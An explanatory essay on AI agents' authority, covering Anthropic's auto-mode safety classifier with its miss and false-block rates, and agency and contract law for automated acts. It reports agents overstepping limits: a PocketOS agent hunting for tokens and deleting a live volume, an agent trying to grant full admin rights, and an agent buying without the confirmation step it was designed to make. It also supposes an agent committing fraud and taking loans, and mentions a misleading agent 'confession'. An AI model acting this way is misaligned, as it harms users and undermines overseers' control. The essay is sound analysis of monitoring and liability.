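Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second language model, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on March 24, a month before the PocketOS deletion. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in it on every plan.

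Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks riskier ones. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

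#### What it misses and what it wrongly blocks

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested them on 52 real out-of-scope actions and on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents:

| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
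| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The slower stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts this because people switch the checks off when a tool constantly interrupts them.

The 17 percent is about 9 of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the quick filter on the same 52 actions, so the results may look better than they should. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

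In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but overestimated how much the user had implicitly authorised. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the classifier took this to cover overwriting the version history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic writes that it has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefits.

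#### 1,053 testers against the classifier

Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier stopped 937 of them (89 percent).

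| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

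The testers probably did worse than developers would at work, because they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer has more reason to read a command that would delete her company's database. The testers knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what it was measuring. The low figure still fits Yan's finding that non-programmers approved most of the unrequested actions an agent asked them about.

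The study may also have favored the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic itself writes that someone who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with auto mode. The study supports the narrower claim that the classifier catches obvious dangers far more often than people who are clicking through a long series of requests.

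Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade them for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the work they did.

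#### Would a check have saved PocketOS?

PocketOS was using Cursor, so Anthropic's classifier was not checking the agent's actions. A similar check could have intervened at two points, when the agent went looking for a token and when it sent the deletion request. Anthropic says its classifier should block an agent from searching for other tokens after a login error. It has also reported a related case from its own staff, in which the classifier stopped an agent that tried to grant full administrative control when it was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data.

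Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice works only if someone knows that a change will affect a live system. PocketOS had assigned the agent a routine job in a test environment and had no reason to think it would affect a live system.

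## "Make $1 million": how agency law fills gaps in an instruction

PocketOS gave its agent a narrow job, and deleting a storage volume fell fairly clearly outside it. A broad goal rules out much less. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make $1 million on a retail web platform" within a few months, starting with "just a $100,000 investment". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed this instruction in 2023 as a test of what AI can do.

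"Make $1 million" works as a test because anyone can check the result, but as a grant of authority it leaves out most of what an agent would need to know. The user hasn't specified which platform to use, what to sell, how to advertise or when to report back. The user also hasn't specified whether the $1 million means profit or sales, and an agent aiming for that much profit would have to take much bigger risks than one aiming for that much in sales.

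### The rule for unstated authority

Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when the agent decides what to do. In a 1999 case that Desai and Riedl cite, a company had authorised someone to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. A federal court in Texas held that this included authority to arrange the workers' housing and transport.

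The phrase "reasonably understands" contains two conditions. The agent must actually believe that the principal has consented to the act, and a reasonable person in the same situation, with the same knowledge, must be able to believe it too. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who receives a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything, so the assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, given the urgency and the lack of instructions. But if the assistant had known that the boss refused to use FedEx, the first condition would fail, even though the choice would look fine to someone who didn't know about the refusal.

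A vaguer instruction generally gives the agent more discretion. A principal who leaves a lot to the agent may regret it later, but still has to accept the agent's reasonable choices.

### From a seller account to fake reviews

Suppose the agent starts by opening a seller account on a large marketplace. It can't sell there without one, so opening the account and accepting the marketplace's standard terms are both necessary acts. The printer-paper agent had a weaker case for opening a supplier account, because it could have bought paper elsewhere.

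Next, the agent spends $40,000 on advertising. Retailers normally advertise, so some spending is incidental to the goal. The amount is harder to judge, because it is 40 percent of the user's money. But nobody can turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by being cautious, so the target suggests the user accepts some risk. If the campaign fails, the loss does not make the spending unauthorised, because the rule depends on what the agent could reasonably have believed beforehand.

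The agent then takes out a $50,000 loan in the user's name to buy more stock. Many retailers borrow, and the loan would help the agent reach the target. But "just a $100,000 investment" could mean either the starting money or the most the user is willing to risk. Kolt notes that agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification, and it seems to apply here, because asking would take a minute and a wrong guess could leave the user in debt. An agent that borrowed without asking would have a weak claim that the user had authorized the loan.

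Finally, the agent describes used phones as new and posts invented reviews, which might raise sales. But agents only have to obey lawful instructions, and Riedl and Desai point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law. No reasonable agent could infer permission for fraud from a sales target. The buyers may still have a claim against the user, whose name was on the listings. It is less clear whether the agent may use lawful pressure, such as a countdown timer beside the price. Some shop owners routinely use such tactics and others would be embarrassed by them, so it depends on what else the user has said or done.

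The rule is less clear about the loan, which could cost the user the most, than about the account and the fraud, where few people would have disagreed anyway.

### Kolt on interpretation and its supports

Kolt sees authority as something the principal and agent work out as the agent interprets the instruction, acts and asks questions, rather than something the principal fixes at the start. The principal may leave some of the instruction vague on purpose. Kolt cites Deborah DeMott, a law professor and the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, who observes that a principal may expect the agent to know more about the work, or may think it impossible to foresee every contingency. For example, someone who wants to make $1 million online may have no opinion about which phone cases sell best.

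Kolt suggests two ways to guide how an AI agent interprets instructions. One is to impose a duty of loyalty, so that the agent fills gaps in the user's interest. The other is to build "humble" agents that treat the user's goal as uncertain and are therefore more likely to ask the user. The older models that Ji and colleagues tested were not humble in this sense, since raising the stakes barely made them more cautious.

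Delegation raises the same problem. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The user who asked for $1 million may not have expected the agent to start ten more agents or hire freelancers to write the listings.

People can leave this much to interpretation partly because they have other ways to control a human agent, which Kolt doubts will work on software. An owner can offer a human shop manager a share of the profits, but an AI agent has no use for money. Developers could try to build agents that value their own resources, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

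Incentives may also address the wrong problem, because AI agents often fail from incompetence rather than lack of motivation. Desai and Riedl describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had an agent run a small shop that stocked an office fridge. The agent turned down good offers, sold items at a loss and fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes, none of which a bonus would have prevented.

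Monitoring is also difficult. An agent running a shop could change thousands of prices in an hour, and a user who checked them all would gain little from having an agent. A second AI system could keep up, but it might make the same mistakes. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them, but Anthropic's classifier can block an action before it happens. The classifier also has to interpret the instruction, however, and most of its known misses were errors of interpretation.

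### Desai and Riedl on software design

Desai and Riedl agree that penalties do not restrain software, but they think Kolt gives too little weight to the tools that do. An AI agent can affect the outside world only through other systems, whose owners set conditions on their use. Most of this interaction happens through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define how one program sends requests to another.

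In one example, a historian called Marla asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have driven the price of a rare book up to $24 million, as happened on Amazon in 2011. The agent tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit.

The safeguard works here because the price is absurdly high. If the book cost $9,000, the payment might well go through, even if Marla didn't want to spend that much. Banks set credit limits based on what customers can repay, which is a poor guide to what they want to buy. Desai and Riedl mention other protections, such as chargebacks, which let a customer contest a payment afterwards, and alerts for large purchases. These give Marla a chance to object if she notices in time.

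Software has an advantage over a human agent when a developer can write the limit into the harness. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal relevant facts but can choose to hide them, whereas a developer can make the harness report every purchase, whatever the model does. In Kolt's example, the developer could also cap total spending at $100,000 and require approval for any loan. These controls are more reliable than the threat of a lawsuit, but someone has to anticipate that the agent might take out a loan before they can restrict it.

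#### Value alignment as implied authority

Riedl and Desai compare the unwritten limits of implied authority with value alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values when their stated goals are incomplete. Developers first train a model to predict text. People or other models then rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This training usually aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that it also makes models better at inferring what a request leaves out.

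The comparison works well for the fake reviews, which are dishonest and harmful, but less well for the loan, because borrowing is neither and an agent might consider it helpful. Implied authority depends on what a particular principal wants, whereas alignment training mostly teaches a model what raters prefer in general.

Riedl and Desai acknowledge that the right inference can change with circumstances. Someone who sends an agent to buy groceries probably wants the best price. If bird flu has just made eggs very expensive, the agent has to guess whether the user would rather pay more or go without. OpenAI's Operator agent once bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and delivery. It did not ask the reporter first, although OpenAI had designed it to check with the user before any significant or irreversible action.

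Desai and Riedl also find that the usual aims leave out loyalty. Suppose a user asks for a phonograph under $450 and the agent buys one for $350. Another shop sells the same model for $300, but the agent's provider earns a commission from the shop the agent chose. The agent has been helpful and stayed within the budget, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl propose that developers train agents to be loyal to users and to disclose that they are acting for someone.

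### Whose agent is it?

Loyalty is difficult partly because people other than the user also give the agent instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, identifies four parties that shape what an agent does. The trainer produces the model, the host adds system instructions, the developer adds prompts and tools, and the user supplies the goal. The paper argues that an agent controlled by so many parties cannot give any one principal undivided loyalty.

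It is also unclear who would be the principal. The paper sets out five possible arrangements and gives examples of several:

- A traveller asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent belongs to the airline, so the traveller is at best a third party.
- An author signs up with LitAI, a fictional literary agency that uses AI to pitch books to publishers. The author may have an agency relationship with the company, but not with its software.
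- A blogger uses Cursor to update a website. Cursor works under the blogger's name, so there is no agency relationship at all.

The user who wants $1 million could be in any of these positions, depending on whether the agent comes from the marketplace, a firm that runs shops for clients, or the user's own computer.

Calling the AI agent a subagent of its provider does not solve the problem. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent who appointed it. Software has no assets to lose, and developers' instructions override users' instructions for safety reasons. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the provider, which would then be fully responsible for what its software does.

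The analogy with human agents can hold even when an AI agent takes instructions from several parties. A human lawyer has to follow the client's wishes, the firm's policies and the rules of the profession. But an AI agent's other instructions are often hidden from the user and may conflict with her interests. Even then, the analogy seems to weaken more for the agent's loyalty than for the scope of its authority. Under section 2.02, scope depends on what the principal said and did. A host's secret instruction to favour a particular lender may explain why the agent took out the loan, but it is not evidence that the user agreed to one.

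### Programs as instruments

The Restatement takes a simpler position. A comment to section 1.04 states that a program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that at present "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In 2006 DeMott compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. On this view, whether the program had authority doesn't matter, because the user opened the seller account, took out the loan and posted the fake reviews through the program.

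Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the comment cites only one article in support and no earlier scholarship on the other side. Matthew Scherer, one of the critics Kolt quotes, argues that agency law already assumes that agents are intelligent, use discretion and sometimes act against instructions, none of which is true of a typewriter.

However, treating AI agents as legal agents could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, notes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. A user could therefore disown an AI agent's most surprising acts, and the agent would have no money to pay for them. Desai and Riedl, who have a similar worry about companies, cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible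 for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. They also mention a business owner who used AI tools to set up a shop, write advertisements and deal with customers, and who honoured the wrong prices that the software quoted.

The instrument view therefore protects third parties well, but it mainly addresses attribution. It does not settle whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts with each other, which a Singapore court had to decide in Quoine v B2C2. It also does not settle whether the user or the provider should bear a loss. If the user sues the provider over the $50,000 loan, a court may still have to decide whether the instruction covered borrowing. Section 2.02 could help with that even if the program isn't legally an agent.

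### When two runs read the instruction differently

Suppose ten users each give the same agent $100,000 and tell it to "make $1 million." In seven runs the agent treats borrowing as part of the job, and in three it treats $100,000 as the limit. This variation is plausible because Yagubyan found that agents are less consistent on ambiguous tasks, and "make $1 million" is vaguer than most office tasks.

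Much of the variation would not matter legally, because authority covers a range of acts. One run might sell phone cases and another garden tools, just as one assistant might choose FedEx and another UPS, and all of these choices could be within the agent's authority.

The loan is different because the runs differ on where the range ends. Under section 2.02, a human agent must actually believe that the principal has consented. If a model's interpretation during a run counted as its belief, seven of the ten users' agents would meet this condition and three would not, although all the users had typed the same words. The users could not have known beforehand which kind of agent they would get. A human agent's belief can also be mistaken or surprising, but it normally comes from a lasting understanding of the principal and the job, and the principal can ask about it in advance. An AI agent asked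 the same question twice might give two different answers, then do something else when it ran the shop.

It is also unclear what would count as a model's belief. Kolt says that how to find out what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question. An agent's written explanation is weak evidence, as the PocketOS "confession" showed. A provider could run the instruction again a hundred times and report that the agent borrowed in 70 of the runs. This would show how the model tends to behave but not what the user meant, since a model could misread an instruction the same way every time.

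#### An objective standard

The best reply is to drop the belief condition for software and keep the reasonableness condition. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the user's instruction and the circumstances, and would ignore how the model interpreted them in a particular run. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue for using objective standards to decide liability for AI systems that have no intentions. Under such a standard, the loan would be authorised for all ten users or for none, assuming their circumstances were the same.

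This makes the scope of authority much more stable, but it has a drawback. The condition about belief protects principals whose agents know something an outsider doesn't. Suppose one of the users told the agent in March, while discussing something else, that she never borrows money. A human agent who remembered this would know that the loan was unauthorised. An objective standard could treat the remark as part of the circumstances, but the harness might have failed to retrieve it, or a summary might have left it out. If the court counts everything the user ever told the agent, the provider is responsible for every memory failure. If it counts only the text the model had during the run, the user loses her protection when the harness drops the remark, and scope again depends on what happened in that run.

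Reasonableness also depends on custom. A court can ask what service station managers ordinarily do, because there have been many of them. AI agents have not been running shops for long, and what they ordinarily do may change with the next model. The court could compare them with human shop managers instead, but an AI agent can list 10,000 products overnight, which no human manager does. Under agency law, agents with special skills must also take more care, but a model's skills are hard to judge because it can explain consumer law and still sell its stock at a loss.

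Two judges could still disagree about what "just a $100,000 investment" means. An objective standard removes the variation between runs but leaves the instruction ambiguous, so a user who wants an answer beforehand still has to predict what a court would decide.

The standard also doesn't restrain the agent directly, and someone else has to bear the loss. If providers had to pay for their agents' unreasonable interpretations, they would have a reason to make the agents ask before borrowing, but also to shift the loss back to users through their terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use these terms to limit what customers can recover.

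## Quoine v B2C2 and the law on unexpected automated acts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to choose between what the maker of a program knew and what a reasonable person would have understood. On the night of April 19, 2017, computer programs had made 13 trades on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. Four judges held that the trades were binding, and one dissented. The majority relied on the fact that people had written every rule the programs followed. The programs were therefore not AI agents, and the majority's answer is hard to apply to agents.

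### A fallback price of 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran the exchange, where customers traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether. An exchange needs a steady supply of offers to buy and sell, and Quoine provided most of them with a program that followed prices on other exchanges. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody noticed, because the error message that should have appeared was switched off. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

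B2C2, an English trading firm, also made offers on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that set B2C2's prices from the 20 best orders available. He gave it a fallback starting price for when there were too few orders. For sales of ether, he first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoin, and finally 10 bitcoin. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. He wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if it ever traded in extraordinary conditions.

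Two other customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange monitored whether they could repay by calculating the cost of buying the ether back at the prices on offer. With hardly any orders left, that cost looked enormous, so the exchange automatically closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best available price. Once the cheaper offers had gone, that was B2C2's fallback price.

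B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had spent about 3,000 bitcoin on its behalf. At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Quoine reversed the trades that day.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not given customers enough notice to make the warning part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades had been a mistake.

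### Why the majority looked to the programmer

People usually have to keep bargains they regret, except in the case of some mistakes that the other side knows about. In 2005 the same court released an online shop from contracts to sell laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers had known that the price was an error. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. If the other party ought to have known but did not, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

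Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority traced the trades back to the software's programmer, Boonen, and concluded that his knowledge was what mattered. The software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, and the firm's staff had played no other part in the trades.

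The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made, but not what he learned afterwards. They included the time after he wrote the program because someone might write a program innocently, then discover that other traders are making mistakes and leave it running to profit from them.

The test was whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that nobody would take his price except by mistake, and whether he set out to profit from such mistakes. Neither was true. He had realised that the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought a trade at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. To expect these trades, he would have had to foresee the forgotten update, the shrinking supply of orders and the forced purchases. His email did not help Quoine, because he sent it after the trades.

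The legal scholars Low and Mik had criticized an earlier ruling in the case. They argued that it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about future mistakes, and they worried that firms could escape the law of mistake altogether by letting software make their contracts. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. Someone who sets an absurd price as a trap can therefore lose the profit without having known who would fall into it or why. This is a good answer for traps, but nobody had planned B2C2's profit.

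The majority also rejected the defence on a narrower ground. The buyers' orders were to buy at the best available price, and the exchange did so. The buyers wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

### What the dissent would have asked

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. Under this test, what Boonen had foreseen when he wrote the program would not matter.

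Mance agreed that the buyers were not mistaken about a contract term, but he relied on equity, a branch of law that gives courts more flexibility to prevent injustice. Under equity, a court could refuse to cancel a trade if cancelling it would harm an innocent third party. He gave Quoine's carelessness less weight than the millions of dollars that B2C2 might gain, and pointed out that a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same breakdown without any carelessness.

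The judges disagreed about which risks people accept when they trade by computer. The majority thought the traders had given up the chance to review each contract before it bound them, and that a court should not give it back afterwards. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", thought the traders had accepted the ordinary risks of automation but not the risk of an obvious malfunction.

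The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which matters when one automated trade leads quickly to others. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although B2C2 did not argue that these sales ruled out a reversal. Mance's test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market price, but it would be much harder to apply at three times the market price, because a reasonable trader might think of several explanations.

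### When nobody wrote the rule

Suppose the office manager's agent is buying a box of printer paper, which normally costs $40. The supplier uses its own AI agent to quote prices and take orders. The supplier's agent quotes $10,000, 250 times the normal price, and the office's agent accepts and pays by card. The manager had set a limit of $200 a month, but her harness did not enforce it and the supplier did not know about it.

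To apply the majority's test, a court would have to find out what the supplier's programmer knew. Each step is harder than it was with Boonen:

1. **Finding the rule.** Boonen's program contained the number 10. The supplier's agent contains no rule that sets the price of paper at $10,000. The price came from the model's training, its instructions, the text it had in front of it and perhaps chance in the choice of tokens.
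2. **Finding the programmer.** One company trained the model, another built the harness, and an employee of the supplier told the agent to get good prices. All of them influenced the quote, but none of them chose it.
3. **Choosing the time.** Boonen settled the fallback price when he wrote it into the program. The agent's model, harness and memory may all have changed since the supplier started using it, so its pricing behaviour may have no comparable date.
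4. **Establishing what the person knew.** The harness developer might know from tests that the agent quotes an absurd price once in 10,000 quotes. That is knowledge of an average, and the developer still had no idea that this office would receive this quote. A court might decide that the developer ought to have known, but it would be stretching a test designed for an offer that someone had chosen.
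5. **Establishing the purpose.** The employee wanted the supplier to make money, which is different from wanting it to exploit mistakes. But an agent told to make money might exploit one anyway.

The fifth step could have the odd result that a supplier is safer the less its staff know about what the agent is doing, which is close to what Low and Mik feared. Suppose the agent's log contains the sentence "The buyer has probably misread the price, so confirm the order quickly." If an employee had written this, it would be strong evidence against the supplier. But no person at the supplier had the thought, so on a strict reading of the majority's test the contract would stand.

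A court could avoid this by treating the contents of the agent's log as known to the supplier, much as courts treat some of what employees know as known to their employer. The Singapore courts did not have to decide whether to do this. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The majority's test works when a person chose the program's output or the rule behind it, so determinism alone did not make Boonen's knowledge relevant. A language model can be deterministic if it always picks the highest-scoring token and its server always adds numbers in the same order. It would then quote $10,000 every time it received the same input, but nobody would have chosen that price. A program that picks at random between two preset prices is not deterministic, but its programmer knows both prices. The court's description of B2C2's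 software partly reflects the importance of human choice, because it adds that the software could not develop its own responses to new conditions.

To apply Mance's test, a court would only have to know the price, the market and how a reasonable paper supplier would understand the order, so it would not need any of the five steps.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it later published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force in a country until that country copies it into its own legislation. This one covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did.

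#### Attribution

Article 7 links each automated action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists factors that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The person need not have known what the system was doing.

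The $10,000 purchase counts as the office's act even though it surprised the manager and exceeded her limit, because an unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution. Whether her instruction gave the agent implied authority is a separate question, and the guide states that Article 7 does not replace agency law.

Attribution also doesn't settle who is liable. The guide describes it as a way of finding the person behind an action, and leaves the consequences to other rules. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind, but decided to leave the matter to judges. The rule might have pointed courts to the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, which would have resembled the Singapore majority's approach.

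#### Unexpected actions

Article 8 starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does, then makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party responsible for the action "could not reasonably have expected" it.
- The other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the first party did not expect it.

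The first condition is objective. According to the guide, it depends on what the party could reasonably have expected when the system acted, given factors such as the type of transaction and usual trade practice. The party's actual expectations are irrelevant. The second condition is met if the other party actually knew, or if a reasonable person in its situation would have known.

The article covers errors in programming and transmission, interference by outsiders, and systems that worked as designed but produced a surprising result. It would therefore cover an agent redirected by a hidden instruction on a web page. It does not cover a person's typing errors.

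The parties can agree on a different rule from Article 8, so a supplier could try to exclude the article in its terms of sale. Article 8 is also optional for countries, and appears in square brackets for those that want a specific rule. A country can therefore adopt the attribution rule, which makes the office responsible for the purchase, without the exception that might release the office. Some of the law's drafters thought that existing contract law was sufficient, and that a special rule might interfere with it.

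#### Contract terms as a substitute

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that two companies could put into their own contract without waiting for legislation. The draft comes from a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms. The institute has not yet approved it.

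The draft offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome: an action outside the purposes or limits in the contract, an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the settings the user chose. An action can meet one definition but not another. If the office's agent had a $200 limit in its settings and paid $210 for paper, the purchase would be unexpected under the third definition but probably not under the second.

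The draft also has four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. One automatically frees the user from the outcome. Another lets the user object, and the two companies then decide together whether to cancel the action. The other two require the user to notify the other side promptly that it does not want to be bound.

None of the four options depends on what the other side knew, so they can protect the user more than Article 8 does. The two options that require notice also let the user keep an unexpected outcome that turns out well. If an agent unexpectedly bought paper just before the price doubled, the office could keep the paper, but if the price halved, it could try to cancel. This is a version of the problem that Desai and Riedl described, in which principals keep their agents' profitable contracts and disown the rest. A narrow definition of an unexpected outcome would reduce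 the problem but not remove it.

### Rules for human errors, consumers and injured parties

#### The US error rule

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every US state has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a binding contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing (section 14). An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to act or respond without human review, so the term includes much simpler software than AI agents.

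Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the result if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. Once she learns of the mistake, she must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if the other side asks her to. She must not have used it or benefited from it. The parties can contract out of Article 8, but not out of this rule.

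The drafters were thinking of someone who types the wrong number into a website. They assumed that electronic agents would operate only within their programming, although an official comment allows courts to adapt the definition if programs learn to act autonomously. The rule gives sellers a good reason to add a confirmation page, because a buyer who had a chance to correct her order cannot invoke the rule.

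#### The European consumer rules

EU consumer law also assumes a human buyer. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a report from a European think tank, points out that the law's rules reflect the needs and weaknesses of human consumers. In 2025 the European Law Institute proposed rules to legislators for consumers who buy through what it calls digital assistants. The proposed rules have no legal force.

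The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes the main protections. Under Article 22, a consumer is not always responsible when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Article 6 is meant to keep consumers in control, mainly by having suppliers of assistants let them confirm or object to transactions. Confirmation under Article 6 may weaken the protection of Article 22, because a consumer who has clicked "confirm" will find it harder to argue that the purchase was unexpected, even if she approved it as carelessly as most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

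At the same event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Her concern is reasonable, because a trader cannot see what the consumer told the assistant. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, supported the project but warned that some of its obligations might be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

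#### Moffatt v Air Canada

The 2024 case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot concerned a wrong statement rather than an unexpected purchase. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to another page on the airline's website, he could not. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

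The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. The finding about reliance resembles the second condition of Article 8. Moffatt did not know that the chatbot was departing from the airline's policy, and a discount for bereaved travellers would not have made him suspicious. He would have had a much weaker case if the chatbot had promised him free flights for life. The decision does not bind other courts.

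#### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 has applied since January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Neither providers nor users can therefore avoid a claim just by blaming the software.

AB 316 stops a company from saying that its agent acted alone, but it leaves other defences in place. A defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, blame another person or company, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had identified foreseeability as one of the main difficulties in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), because AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users foresee.

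That argument may be weaker than it sounds, because negligence law usually requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A provider that has measured how often its agents overspend would have trouble arguing that overspending was unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted the $10,000 box of paper. Its forecasts of average rates would then be evidence against it, which could discourage it from making them.

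### Two rules applied to the $10,000 box

Under Article 8, the office would first have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the purchase. This should be easy, because paper is a routine product with a well-known price. The supplier might reply that the provider had warned customers about occasional pricing errors. According to the guide, information about a system can be relevant, but users may not readily understand it. If a general warning were enough, providers could remove the protection from all their customers by issuing one.

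The second condition is harder to apply because nobody at the supplier saw the order. Anyone there who saw an order for a $10,000 box of paper would have known that the office did not expect it. The guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation". If that situation includes being asleep while an agent takes orders, the supplier had no reason to know, but if the reasonable person is looking at the order, the supplier ought to have known. Article 8 therefore does not resolve much of the disagreement between Mance and the majority.

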